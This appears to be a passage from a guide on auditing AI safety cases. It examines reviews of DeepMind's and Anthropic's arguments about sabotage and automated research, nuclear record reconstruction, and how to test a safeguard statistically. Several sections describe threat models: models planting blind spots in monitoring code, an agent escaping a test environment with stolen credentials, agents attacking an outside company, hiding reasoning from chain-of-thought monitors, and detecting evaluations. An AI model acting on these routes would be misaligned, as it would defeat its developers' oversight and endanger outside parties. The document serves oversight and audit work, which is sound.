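The reviewers report that DeepMind bases its claim that a misaligned model would need top human-level stealth on a comparison with human employees. Companies' oversight has historically been enough to stop all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over the company, so a model under comparable oversight would have to be as good at evading it as those employees are.

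DeepMind labelled the evidence for the human part of this reasoning "threat modelling and examples". The reviewers looked for both and found a short paragraph stating the analogy, with no formal threat modelling, worked examples, case studies or data. The paper does describe how a model could do damage by sabotaging code, research or decisions. The reviewers thought these descriptions were a useful start but informal, and did not count them as support for the premise about humans. They had to open the source to learn that the premise, which seemed to have evidence in the diagram, had almost none.

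The analogy also assumes that ordinary oversight has prevented severe harm by insiders, that companies watch AI agents at least as closely as they watch people, and that the agents resemble people in the ways that make oversight work. DeepMind itself raised doubts about the comparison but did not resolve them. It noted that companies might oversee AI less strictly to save money, and that a model can act much faster than a person and has more opportunities to do harm. One of DeepMind's own evaluations also casts doubt on the analogy because, by the reviewers' account, models swayed human decisions 35 to 56% of the time without detection.

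The citations for situational awareness had a different problem. DeepMind cited an essay by Ajeya Cotra and a paper by Richard Ngo and colleagues as showing that severe harm requires situational awareness. The reviewers read both and found them relevant, but neither establishes that "basic" awareness is the right threshold. Cotra's essay supports the idea that deliberate scheming takes some awareness, but doesn't establish how much. Ngo and colleagues argue that awareness enables deception, and also discuss failures that need no awareness. An auditor who checked only that the citations existed and were on topic would have accepted them.

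### Can an accident refute a claim about sabotage?

The reviewers then looked for cases in which people under ordinary oversight had caused severe harm without exceptional stealth, and put forward two. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and caused losses estimated at $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012 faulty code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million.

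Knight Capital's loss was less than half of the reviewers' $1 billion threshold, so by their definition it was not severe harm. The CrowdStrike loss clearly was, so it contradicts the premise as DeepMind worded it, that humans under default oversight cannot cause severe harm.

Still, both events were accidents, and DeepMind was writing about sabotage. A fairer version of its premise is that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm *on purpose* unless they are exceptionally good at hiding it. Nobody at CrowdStrike was trying to cause harm or hide anything, so the outage doesn't directly contradict this version.

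It does give some reason to doubt it. An engineer can do on purpose anything they could do by mistake, and a check that missed an honest error would probably miss the same lines submitted in bad faith. If the damage takes less than an hour, the saboteur doesn't need to stay hidden afterwards. The reviewers similarly say that access to a privileged route into operations and the failure of ordinary controls were what mattered in both cases.

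On the other side, companies release enormous numbers of software updates, and hardly any cause a global outage. The CrowdStrike case shows that a change can pass the checks and do great damage, but a saboteur has to find such a change in advance, possibly without being able to test it. That is hard, but it takes engineering skill more than stealth, so it doesn't help DeepMind's argument much. DeepMind's better reply is that some of the harms it had in mind, such as taking over a company, would take a long time, and a saboteur would have to stay hidden throughout.

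So the accidents refute the premise as worded but only weaken the fairer version. Testing that version requires cases of deliberate, covert harm. The reviewers mention one in an appendix but say little about it. In 2008 the French bank Société Générale disclosed that a trader had concealed huge unauthorised positions, which cost it about €4.9 billion. This is a stronger counter-example than either accident. DeepMind could answer that the trader must have had top human-level stealth, since he got away with it for so long, and nobody could prove otherwise because DeepMind never defined the term precisely. Until someone does, the premise can't be tested properly, and the auditor can record it only as unsupported.

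Two of the reviewers later returned to the premise that oversight works as well on AI as on humans. In the follow-up, Barrett and colleagues tried to reuse DeepMind's safety case for an imagined company, RobotCorp, that wanted to write robot software with a coding agent built on Gemini 2.5. They replaced the premise with specific controls because it lacked evidence.

They also argued that DeepMind's inability case was really a control case. In *Toward Safety Cases For AI Scheming*, a harm inability argument has to hold even if the developer makes no attempt to control the system, whereas a harm control argument relies on the controls to prevent the harm. DeepMind's argument relied on oversight inside the company, and a customer who buys the model doesn't get Google's oversight.

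### Defeaters and other routes to harm

Two reviewers each searched one branch of the diagram for defeaters, node by node, and then criticised each other's work. They published a list of 20, half of which DeepMind had already raised in its own paper. DeepMind deserves credit for raising them, but a developer that names a doubt still has to answer it or explain why the remaining risk is acceptable. DeepMind said it expected its case to hold in the near future, but it did not estimate the risks or give reasons for accepting them.

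Each entry in the list names the node it attacks, so readers can see what else depends on that node. For RobotCorp, Barrett and colleagues also recorded the status and severity of each defeater. One of their entries notes that the target of 1 in 10,000 in their own top claim had no derivation. They specialise in safety arguments, and they had still made the same kind of omission as gap C in the invented case.

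Working out routes to harm independently is a way to test whether the developer's list of dangers is complete. The reviewers described one slow route in which a model helps write the monitoring software and safety tests that Google will use on later models. The model leaves small blind spots, and a more capable successor exploits them months later. The reviewers thought this would generally not require stealth, because people could hardly check the volume of code a model produces. They rated the route's plausibility as low to moderate, but rising.

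Other routes begin with an employee's mistake. In one scenario, a safety researcher runs an agent in a test environment with a privileged account and unrestricted internet access, and the agent takes credentials and establishes itself outside the company. The reviewers judged stealth and situational awareness helpful here but not necessary. Their paper is dated April 2026. Three months later, OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which makes the scenario look more realistic. But the attack doesn't show that a model could manage without stealth and situational awareness, because Barrett and colleagues cite it as a display of both.

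When the auditor compares the lists, a route missing from the developer's list is a fault only if the claim, as worded, needed to cover it. The auditor should note for each missing route whether this is the case. If DeepMind had limited its main claim to scheming, for example, it could have left out harm from honest errors, provided it said so.

For the invented safeguard, the complete desk review would fit in a small table:

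| Step | What the auditor writes (invented case) |
|---|---|
| Claims | Published: fewer than 1 in 100 harmful requests get past. Implied: the safeguard is always running; the developer can recognise a harmful request |
| Coverage | No definition of "harmful request"; no model version, group of users or end date |
| Argument | 50 failed attempts lead straight to the claim |
| Warrants | Number of attempts: absent (gap A). Likeness to real misuse: absent (gap B). Acceptability of the limit: absent (gap C) |
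| Sources | The developer cites none |
| Defeaters | All 50 attempts may have used the same kind of request |
| Routes to harm | A user splits a harmful request into harmless-looking parts. The developer has no list to compare |

### What the reviewers could not settle

The reviewers also tried to weigh DeepMind's evidence formally by asking, for each claim, how much more likely the test results would be if the claim were true than if it were false. They judged that the results gave moderate support to the claim that the model lacked top human-level stealth on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked the stealth that would matter in real use. They reached a similar verdict on situational awareness. They published no numerical scores because the judgements were too subjective and the tests overlapped too much.

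The two people who weighed the evidence said that doing so forced them to examine it from different angles, but that the outputs "were not directly useful". They recommend the weighing only if time permits. Nine of the eleven tests of situational awareness depended on whether the model noticed that it had to change a configuration file to finish its task. This is one of the most telling facts about the evidence, and an auditor can find it without a formal method by reading the descriptions of the tests.

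It is harder to say how much Assurance 2.0 contributed. Bloomfield helped create the method and was one of the reviewers, so the reviewers' favourable verdict on it is not independent. Many of their eventual concerns had already come up when each reviewer first read the paper alone, before any structured analysis, although they had studied the method the week before, which may have sharpened that first reading. A reasonable guess is that the structured work mostly turned loose doubts into precise ones about particular steps. That would still be useful, since a developer can dismiss general unease much more easily than an objection to a specific premise.

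The reviewers never established whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on a release. The model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro cited the case and reported that an experimental version of the model had not reached the company's alert thresholds for dangerous capabilities. But a version of DeepMind's safety framework published after both documents called its approach to misalignment exploratory. The reviewers found the record ambiguous and applied the standard for a deployment decision, which was a severe choice. If DeepMind meant the case as research, the missing system model and the vague setting are ordinary limits of a research paper, and the criticisms matter mainly to anyone who wants to rely on the case for a release. The reviewers themselves say that the gaps reflect the state of the field and are not unique to DeepMind.

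The published review contains no reply from DeepMind. The reviewers think closer contact would also have changed how they spent their time. They found grounds for rejecting the case very early, and could have sent it back then with a request for the missing system model and risk analysis. Instead, they spent part of their four person-months building substitutes for documents that DeepMind may already have had.

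## Asking the developer for the missing reasoning

After the desk review, the auditor has a list of steps that lack a documented reason. The auditor then asks the developer about each one.

Take the invented safeguard and its 50 failed attempts. "Why do you think 50 attempts are enough?" invites a justification written for the auditor. The auditor learns more by asking for four things:

1. The earliest dated record, made before the decision, that gives a reason for it.
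2. The name of the person who made the judgement.
3. The alternatives that person weighed.
4. The result that would have changed the decision.

The name of the person who chose the number gives the auditor someone to interview. Asking about alternatives helps because people who really chose a number can often remember one they rejected. The fourth answer shows whether the evidence could ever have counted against the claim, and the auditor can sometimes check it with arithmetic. In the invented case, one success in 50 attempts is a rate of 2 in 100, already above the published limit of 1 in 100, so a developer that says it would have tolerated two or three successes contradicts its own claim.

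| Gap (invented case) | Record to ask for | What would have changed the decision? |
|---|---|---|
| A, number of attempts | The first test plan or message that sets the number at 50 | How many successes would have stopped publication? |
| B, likeness to real misuse | The source of the 50 requests, and the notes of whoever selected them | What kind of real request would have shown that the selection was too narrow? |
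| C, acceptability of the limit | The memo or minutes in which someone accepted 1 in 100 | How much harm per successful request would have made the limit too high? |

Each question should name one claim and one step in its derivation. The auditor should also say in advance that "we have no record" and "nobody considered it" are acceptable answers, because a conscientious employee may otherwise feel obliged to supply a justification after the fact.

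### Telling a record from a later explanation

METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, has reviewed three of Anthropic's arguments about risk. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists the unpublished evidence under three headings: materials that already existed, written answers to the reviewers' questions, and spoken answers in interviews. Any auditor could sort evidence the same way. The existing materials included the evidence Anthropic had used to decide that its model Claude Opus 4 was below one of the company's danger thresholds. Anthropic's staff had compiled that evidence before METR asked them anything.

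It isn't always obvious when a document was written. The date at the top is weak evidence because anyone can type one, and copying a file can reset the date the computer stores. A version history is better evidence, and so is the email the document was first attached to, especially if it went to someone outside the team.

A document's contents can also help show when it was written. A plan written before a test can't mention the result. A memo that repeats the auditor's phrasing, or uses a product name the company chose months after the decision, was probably written after its stated date. Notes from the time also tend to include abandoned options and worries that came to nothing, while later explanations tend to answer only the question asked. This last sign is only suggestive, since some engineers leave such details out of their notes even at the time.

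### An answer that changed when METR asked again

Anthropic wrote its 2025 report as practice for obligations it might later have under its own safety policy, according to *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. The company argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR received the unredacted report in August, along with a critical review by an internal Anthropic team and sample data from tests of model behaviour.

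METR then sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions that METR's assessment would depend on. Anthropic had to say whether it could confirm each one and briefly explain why. Several concerned the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, which monitors read for signs of bad intent. If training penalises a model for what it writes there, the model may learn to leave out the incriminating parts, and the monitors will see less.

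Anthropic first indicated that its training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. METR asked how much pressure there had been. It also asked how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitors, what it knew about a "deceptive AI" persona in early snapshots of the model, how it had calculated the growth in computing power between models, and whether any employee had blown the whistle on the report. When Anthropic looked into the training question, it found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible. It acknowledged internal miscommunications about this, which became clear only because METR asked, and revised parts of its report.

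Nothing suggests that the first answer was dishonest. An employee probably confirmed the assumption from memory, and someone checked the training records only when asked for the extent. For the same reason, the auditor of the invented safeguard should ask for the list of 50 requests, not whether they were realistic.

The correction affected METR's assessment. Anthropic had claimed that Opus 4 couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR objected that a model might learn not to write down misaligned reasoning at all, especially under this kind of training pressure, and recorded this as a significant issue. It still agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was very low, partly because Opus 4's capabilities were limited.

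METR also tried to check the written answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them. Anthropic openly called for volunteers with relevant knowledge, and METR could contact them and other employees privately. By the time of publication, METR had interviewed one employee and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. One interview is weak support for the answers, since a single employee is unlikely to know first-hand about training, monitoring and whistleblowing.

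METR had asked Anthropic to make the completed checklist available to employees, who might spot mistakes in it. But an employee who has read the official answers is less useful as an independent witness, so the auditor can interview people first and circulate the answers afterwards. In the invented case, the auditor would ask two engineers separately how the team settled on 50, before showing either of them a document, and then compare both accounts with the test script. A disagreement wouldn't prove that either engineer was lying, but it would show the auditor which record to ask for next.

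An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues. The published version listed 3 significant and 9 minor issues, a few of them new. The number fell mostly because Anthropic had revised its report or answered METR's points.

### More than two dozen questions about Claude Opus 4.6

In February 2026 Anthropic made a similar argument about sabotage by a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, the reviewers again received the unredacted text and a draft of the internal review. They asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions, some of which took several rounds of messages.

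Some answers reduced METR's doubts. Anthropic had scanned the environments in which the model practises tasks during training, looking for any that rewarded it for seeking power. Anthropic told METR privately that the scan had failed on 4% of the environments, but that people had done a basic check of those. After learning this and other details of the scans, METR downgraded the issue from significant to minor.

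Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks unnoticed. In another answer, it told METR that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model's real performance was probably lower. This made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report contained errors nobody had caught, and an auditor would need to record both effects.

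When a private answer fully resolved an objection, METR usually kept the objection in its published list and marked it as resolved by private correspondence. Readers can therefore see that the public report does not answer the objection. Deleting it would have made Anthropic's published argument look more complete than it was.

METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but had two major disagreements. The first was that Opus 4.6 might be able to tell when it was being tested, which would weaken the evidence from tests of its behaviour. The second was that Anthropic had offered very little evidence for an upper limit on what the model could do by itself. METR also said its confidence rested partly on the public having already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

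Anthropic received a draft of METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* on 25 February and sent back a revised version of its report on 3 March. METR assessed the revised text for a second edition of the review and dropped two significant and six minor issues. One of the significant issues was that Anthropic had attributed misalignment mainly to reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for success at tasks, although earlier stages might cause it too. METR's rating of the related claim rose from "mostly agree" to "agree".

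After the revision, METR still had both major disagreements and remained uncertain whether Opus 4.6 was "very unlikely" to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. Answering these objections required new experiments, while a week of rewriting is only enough to fix an incomplete argument. METR expected Anthropic to publish a text similar to the March revision, and recommended that readers start with its review of the February version.

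### Anthropic's argument about automated research

METR's third review, in May 2026, concerned a different danger. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated February, has a section on AI models that could carry out research and development (R&D) by themselves. Such models might advance a technical field so fast that they upset the balance of power between nations, or they might cause catastrophic harm if they had dangerous goals of their own. In outline, Anthropic argued:

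1. Claude Opus 4.6 is not at, or very close to, the point of fully automating R&D in key domains. AI research serves as an early proxy for the others.
2. This is sufficient to consider the risk low for the time being.
3. The risk of a catastrophe is therefore very low.

The third step adds the word "very", which is not in the second. Anthropic attributes the stronger conclusion to the same limits on the model's capabilities, so an auditor would want to know what justified the change.

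Anthropic's tests supported the first step less than they once might have. Opus 4.6 solved, on average, about 21 of 45 hard problems in a software engineering benchmark. On one internal suite of AI research tasks, it scored at or near the top of the scale for most tasks. On another internal suite, it scored 0.613. A score below 0.6 would have let Anthropic rule out that the model was equivalent to an entry-level researcher. Anthropic also estimated that progress between its models had been fairly steady, but had low confidence in this estimate.

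Once Opus 4.6 passed 0.6, this test could no longer rule out that the model could replace a researcher. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its technical staff. They judged whether better tools and scaffolding (the software built around a model) could make Opus 4.6 a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Anthropic reported that "none of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined".

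The fourth question from the start of this section applies here. Anthropic gave a score at which the second test suite would stop being reassuring, but no corresponding number for the survey, so a reader can't tell how many worried employees would have changed the conclusion.

### The gaps METR found

METR began this review on 6 March. Anthropic gave it an unpublished supplement containing an internal review, some results from monitoring the pace of progress, the survey questions, and details of the company's follow-up with respondents. METR also had Anthropic's answers from the previous review. It sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft on 14 April.

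The list of questions mattered because, according to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the lowest answer available on the crucial question was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 employees had thought the chance was 40%, they could all have ticked that box, and Anthropic could have reported the same result. A 40% chance would be hard to reconcile with a very low risk. METR suggested adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

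METR also doubted that the respondents could judge such a chance accurately. Its randomised trials of how AI affects software developers' productivity had made it sceptical of what people report about AI's effect on their own work. It was especially sceptical of guesses about the most a model could achieve from people who hadn't used it much.

Both objections concern the evidence for Anthropic's first step. So does METR's complaint that Anthropic gave no explicit argument for treating AI research as an early proxy. METR thought the proxy was probably good. But if AI could automate dangerous work in biology or cybersecurity before it could automate AI research, a survey of AI researchers would give no warning.

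The objection to the second step is more fundamental, because it would hold even if every respondent were right. Suppose AI systems did all the engineering, ran all the experiments and analysed the results, while people chose only the overall direction. Research wouldn't be fully automated, so Anthropic's first step would be true, but progress could still become fast enough to be dangerous. METR agreed with the first step and the conclusion but rated itself "uncertain" about the second step, which in a safety case would be the warrant linking the evidence-level claim to the top claim.

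METR treated some other faults as minor. The survey had a small sample of sixteen people. They read in the introduction that their answers would help the company decide whether the model had reached a danger threshold, and the table containing the key question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR thought this wording might nudge people towards reassuring answers.

### Five employees who changed their minds

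The survey's headline result differed from the employees' first answers. Anthropic disclosed in the model's system card that three respondents had called the replacement likely and two had thought it already possible. Anthropic contacted these five and concluded that they had been forecasting an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model's abilities on reflection.

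METR thought that people might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey. It had no reason to believe that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, but it had seen only summaries of the exchanges. Even if nobody felt pressure, the follow-up could only lower the number of worried employees, because Anthropic selectively contacted people whose answers implied higher risk. Some of the other eleven might also have misunderstood the threshold, in the opposite direction, and the follow-up wouldn't have found them.

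Anthropic's correspondence with METR then showed that one of the five had not directly answered the question after the follow-up. Anthropic had counted this person as a "no" because they were "clearly answering something different" the first time. The accurate count after follow-up was fifteen people who put the chance below 50% and one who gave no direct answer.

METR had also missed this when it discussed the same survey in its March review, writing that all five had changed their answers to negative ones. The mistake came out only when METR obtained more detail about the follow-ups. An auditor in the same position should ask for the 16 original answers and the dated follow-up messages. One miscounted answer doesn't change much by itself, but it shows how easily errors can enter a summary of a summary, even when the reviewer is careful.

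### METR's verdict

METR wrote that it did not think Anthropic's report "adequately supports its conclusion". Based on the original report alone, METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low, but other evidence led it to agree. METR's own evaluations had indicated that Opus 4.6 could not do the research in question, and after months of public use there were no credible reports that the model had automated a dangerous field. Anthropic's private answers, which included examples of the model's mistakes, also helped persuade METR but would not have been enough by themselves.

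This is a reasonable way to reach a conclusion about the model, but it doesn't show how Anthropic reached its own. Anthropic made its claim in February, before the months of public experience, so it can't have based the claim on them. The lack of public reports is also weaker evidence about AI research than about most other fields, because AI companies would probably be the first to automate AI research and outsiders might not hear about it for some time.

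METR said that without the outside evidence, it would probably have asked for much more information, and would have classed some issues as critical if the replies were inadequate. A reviewer who already has good evidence from elsewhere has less reason to keep asking, which may have left some of Anthropic's reasoning unexamined in this case.

### What changed in the updated review

On 27 April METR gave Anthropic two versions of its review. The original assessed the risk report as it stood. The updated one assumed that Anthropic would make two corrections:

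- It would make clear that one respondent had never directly said the chance was below 50%.
- It would add the word "modest" to its description of the scaffolding improvements.

The second correction matters because the survey had asked only about modest improvements. An employee could doubt that modest improvements would turn Opus 4.6 into a replacement researcher and still think that larger ones might. By leaving out "modest", Anthropic had slightly overstated what its staff had ruled out.

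METR assumed Anthropic would make both corrections, so it removed one significant and one minor issue and said it had no remaining objection to how Anthropic presented its evidence. It kept its other objections to the reasoning and its verdict that the evidence was inadequate. The corrections would make the account of the survey accurate, but they wouldn't give the survey a finer scale or explain why partial automation was safe.

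Anthropic may not have made the corrections. In its announcement of 8 May, METR (2026) still described them as expected, and said it would publish a further review if changes in the public version materially affected its opinions. The February text of Anthropic's report has the original sentence about "none of the participants" and lacks the word "modest", but neither document shows whether Anthropic later replaced that text. An auditor should therefore record the corrections as expected but unconfirmed, and should not cite the updated review as proof that Anthropic published them.

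In August, Anthropic raised its broad estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic also reported signs that models' ability to do automated research was accelerating. This makes METR's objection about partial automation look more important, though it doesn't refute METR's agreement in May, which covered only Opus 4.6 and less capable models.

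### Reviewing a case is not building one

When METR announced its 2025 review, it distinguished reviewing a developer's argument from an assessment in which outsiders build their own case for risk or safety. Anthropic had chosen which dangers to discuss and presented the evidence, and METR had criticised the result. Questioning a developer can expose a weak step in its argument, but may not reveal a danger it never considered. METR said it also wanted third parties to do independent assessments, perhaps with different threat models.

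METR also acknowledged that it had to accept many of Anthropic's answers in good faith, and that its methods would not withstand a developer who tried to game the review. For instance, it could not directly verify the figures it received for the growth in computing power between models. Interviewing employees separately makes a false answer harder to sustain, but they still work for the company, and the records come from its files.

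In both 2026 reviews, Anthropic had a general right to veto publication but did not use it. METR wants future arrangements to allow only the redaction of sensitive information. On 29 April, Anthropic changed its policy so that its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in the company's governance, can request external reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers. That could reduce management's control over who asks the questions. The trust had not requested a review of the August report, according to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

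The May verdict also covers more than METR had examined. METR agreed that the risk from automated R&D was very low "in any domain", but it lacked expertise in fields such as biological weapons and cybersecurity, so it had not looked deeply into whether AI research would be automated first. Its agreement is therefore stronger evidence about AI research, where it had run its own tests, than about those fields.

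## What to do when no derivation exists

Sometimes the file is empty, the interviews turn up nothing, and the developer admits that nobody can say why the claim should be true. The auditor can't call the claim false on that basis, but someone still has to decide what happens next. There are four options, and a developer can combine them:

1. Rebuild the derivation. The developer writes the missing argument now, from the records and people it still has. This is most useful when later decisions will depend on the claim, because a written argument tells people which changes would undermine it.
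2. Test the claim directly. A good test produces evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's memory of the original decision.
3. Narrow the claim. The developer replaces the published sentence with one that the existing evidence supports. This is fast and cheap.
4. Restrict the system. The developer limits its use until one of the other three is done, which protects people while nobody knows whether the claim is true.

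### How American nuclear plants rebuilt their records

A nuclear plant's design basis consists of the functions each system must perform and the values its designers chose as limits. In the 1980s, inspectors from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) found that many plants could not produce a complete design basis. At Turkey Point in Florida, a backup supply of nitrogen kept certain cooling-water valves working if the normal air supply failed. The plant's procedures and training were based on the assumption that the nitrogen would last 15 to 20 minutes. When the plant first tested this, the nitrogen lasted 6 to 7 minutes.

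Imbro (1991), in *An Assessment of Design Control Practices and Design Reconstitution Programs*, reports on a survey of six power companies and one reactor supplier. The report is usually cited by its NRC number, NUREG-1397. Most of the companies were rebuilding their design documents, each in its own way. The survey team's advice, which was not binding, comes to five steps:

1. List the documents that ought to exist before searching for them.
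2. Search the archives of the company, the reactor supplier and the firm that engineered the plant.
3. Rank the missing documents by their importance to safety.
4. Rebuild the essential ones quickly. For the others, consider whether test data can take their place.
5. Check that each document is technically sound and matches the plant as it now stands.

Only one of the six companies had made such a list. Without one, a company can finish its search and still not know which calculations are missing. For the invented safeguard, the list would have one entry for each of gaps A, B and C. The auditor could write it from the published claim before opening the file.

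The team did not think a company had to rebuild everything. For example, if engineers reanalysed a large enough sample of pipe supports and found adequate safety margins, they could leave the remaining calculations until someone wanted to modify a support.

The companies were weakest at checking. Most accepted an old calculation because it existed, without examining its assumptions or method. One did better by checking the assumptions in its analyses against data from abnormal events, such as a lightning strike that cut off its outside power. The reactor supplier said that where no written basis survived, the people who had worked on the original design could agree on what the basis had been and file their consensus. It urged companies to do this while those engineers were still working. An auditor should keep such a record but treat it as a new argument.

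One company estimated that rebuilding required 1,500 staff hours and about $300,000 per summary document. The companies planned between 18 and 84 documents each. If the first company's estimate held elsewhere, a programme would have cost between about $5 million and $25 million.

### From voluntary repair to answers under oath

In an August 1992 policy statement, attached to its *Request for Information Pursuant to 10 CFR 50.54(f)* (1996), the NRC recommended that every plant operator assess its design documents and be able to show that the plant matched its design basis. Operators could show this with test data as well as calculations. If information was missing, they were to decide whether and how soon to regenerate it based on its importance to safety.

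The NRC also planned to ask all operators to describe their programmes. All but one of those who commented on the draft thought the request unnecessary, and the NRC dropped it in 1993. Around the same time it cut back its most labour-intensive design inspections, partly because the industry was already working on the problem.

In 1996 inspectors found serious discrepancies at the Millstone, Haddam Neck and Maine Yankee plants. At Millstone, some protective relays were not set as the design basis required. At Haddam Neck, the calculations for the size of the backup batteries contradicted the plant's safety report. Some of Haddam Neck's problems needed only corrected calculations, but others required changes to the plant or its procedures, and nobody could have told which were which from the paperwork alone.

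The NRC concluded that voluntary efforts had "not been effective in all cases". In October 1996, according to an NRC (1997) staff paper, it wrote to the operators of all nuclear power plants. Each had 120 days to explain, under oath, why it had concluded that its equipment and procedures were consistent with the design basis. An operator with no rebuilding programme had to justify not having one. The letter was very close to a demand for a derivation, and it came four years after the NRC first recommended that operators put their records in order.

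Operators also worried that a thorough search would produce a long list of reportable problems and make them look worse than a company that had not searched. Imbro answers that the NRC would see a larger number of reports as a sign of a comprehensive programme. By 1996 the Commission had gone further and approved a change to its penalties. For two years it could waive fines for certain discrepancies if an operator was looking for them voluntarily, and afterwards it could impose larger fines for those that its own inspectors found. An AI regulator could use the same approach with developers who come forward about claims they can't support.

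### Reasoning written to fit the conclusion

The main danger in rebuilding a derivation is that the writer already knows what it is supposed to prove. On 2 September 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft type had a safety case, which BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had drawn up with QinetiQ as independent adviser, according to an extract in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*.

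*The Nimrod Review* (2009), the official inquiry, called the Nimrod's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". The safety case had taken nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the passages quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. The inquiry blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. It found that careful work would have identified the fire risks from a hot-air duct and an in-flight refuelling modification, and would have prevented the loss of the aircraft. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reprints the inquiry's summary, which includes these findings.

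Thirty years of flying provides evidence about how often a type of aircraft crashes, but much less about which parts could start a fire. A safety case is supposed to identify those parts. An AI developer who cites several months of public use without a disaster is making a similar argument from a much shorter record.

In *Zen and Safety Cases*, Haddon-Cave (2017) looks back on the Nimrod inquiry he led and lists faults in the military's safety cases, including "archaeological documentary exercises", "audits of process only" and "prior assumptions of safety". His inquiry had recommended renaming safety cases "Risk Cases". This might help a little, since someone asked for a risk case at least has to look for risks. But the Nimrod also had an independent adviser, so bringing in an outsider is not enough if the outsider also assumes the system is safe.

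A better protection is to ask the writer a question whose answer is still open. If the invented developer tells a statistician to document why 50 attempts were enough for a limit of 1 in 100, the statistician will probably write the best available defence. If the developer instead hands over the 50 results without mentioning the claim and asks what limit they support, the statistician will answer about 6 in 100. The developer then learns that Gap A is an error as well as missing paperwork.

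Similarly, one of the power companies in the 1989 survey built new computer models of its fluid systems instead of recreating each missing calculation. It used the models to check whether the systems would work as intended, and found several design problems that it classed as potentially high-risk.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, consider civil nuclear power the closest parallel to frontier AI among the industries they examine. They concede that the sources and likelihood of an AI catastrophe can seem unclear by comparison, though they think better catalogues of AI risks are narrowing the difference. This lack of clarity matters at the first step of rebuilding a derivation. A nuclear engineer can list the calculations a cooling system needs because the accidents it must survive are written down, but AI developers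 have no agreed list of accidents to work from.

There is also less design reasoning to recover for an AI model than for a nuclear plant. An engineer chose the size of each pump in the plant for a reason, and another engineer can work out from physics whether the pump is big enough. Most of what goes on inside an AI model comes out of training and was not chosen by anyone, and no calculation leads from the training data to a figure such as 1 in 100. A developer can rebuild the reasoning behind its own decisions, such as when to stop testing, but the model's behaviour never had a design rationale to rebuild. For claims about behaviour, rebuilding therefore depends much more on new tests than it did in the nuclear industry.

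AI developers may also have less time. The reactor supplier in the survey spoke of programmes lasting three to five years, which is reasonable for a plant that will run for decades, but an AI developer may replace its model several times in that period.

### Testing the invented claim

In the invented case, 50 harmful requests all failed to get past the safeguard. Let p be the true share of such requests that would succeed. If the attempts are independent, the chance that n of them all fail is (1 − p)^n. For a small p this chance is high, and it falls as p rises. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which the chance has fallen to 5%:

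(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 50 attempts the bound is 5.8%, almost six times the published limit. A safeguard that let through 2 in 100 attempts, twice the limit, would still block all 50 about 36% of the time. The result is therefore weak evidence that the safeguard meets the claim.

The 95% means that a tester who always calculates the bound this way will set it too low at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that this particular safeguard has a 95% probability of having a failure rate below 5.8%, since that probability would also depend on what the tester had reason to believe beforehand.

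The developer needs 299 attempts with no successes to bring the bound below 1%. If some attempts succeed, the tester uses the same method but finds the rate at which that many successes or fewer would occur only 5% of the time.

| Attempts (invented case) | Successes | Observed rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 0% | 5.8% |
| 299 | 0 | 0% | just under 1% |
| 299 | 2 | 0.7% | 2.1% |
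| 628 | 2 | 0.3% | just under 1% |

Two successes in 299 attempts are a rate of 0.7%, which is below the limit, but the upper bound is 2.1%. That result would neither support nor refute the claim, and the auditor has to report it that way. An inconclusive result is quite likely even for a decent safeguard. One with a true rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has only about a 22% chance of getting through 299 attempts without a success. A developer that expects a rate near that should plan a larger test from the start and decide how many successes it can tolerate.

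### Why the plan has to come first

These bounds assume that the tester fixed the number of attempts before starting. Suppose a safeguard's true rate is exactly 1%, so that the claim is barely false. The safeguard has a 5% chance of surviving 299 attempts. If the developer runs five separate batches of 299 and reports only the best one, the chance that at least one batch is clean is about 22%. Continuing a disappointing test until the total looks better causes a similar problem.

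The plan should therefore state in advance:

- how many attempts there will be, and how many successes would count as failing the test;
- where the requests come from and how the tester selects them;
- what counts as a success, including partial answers;
- what happens if the developer changes the safeguard halfway through.

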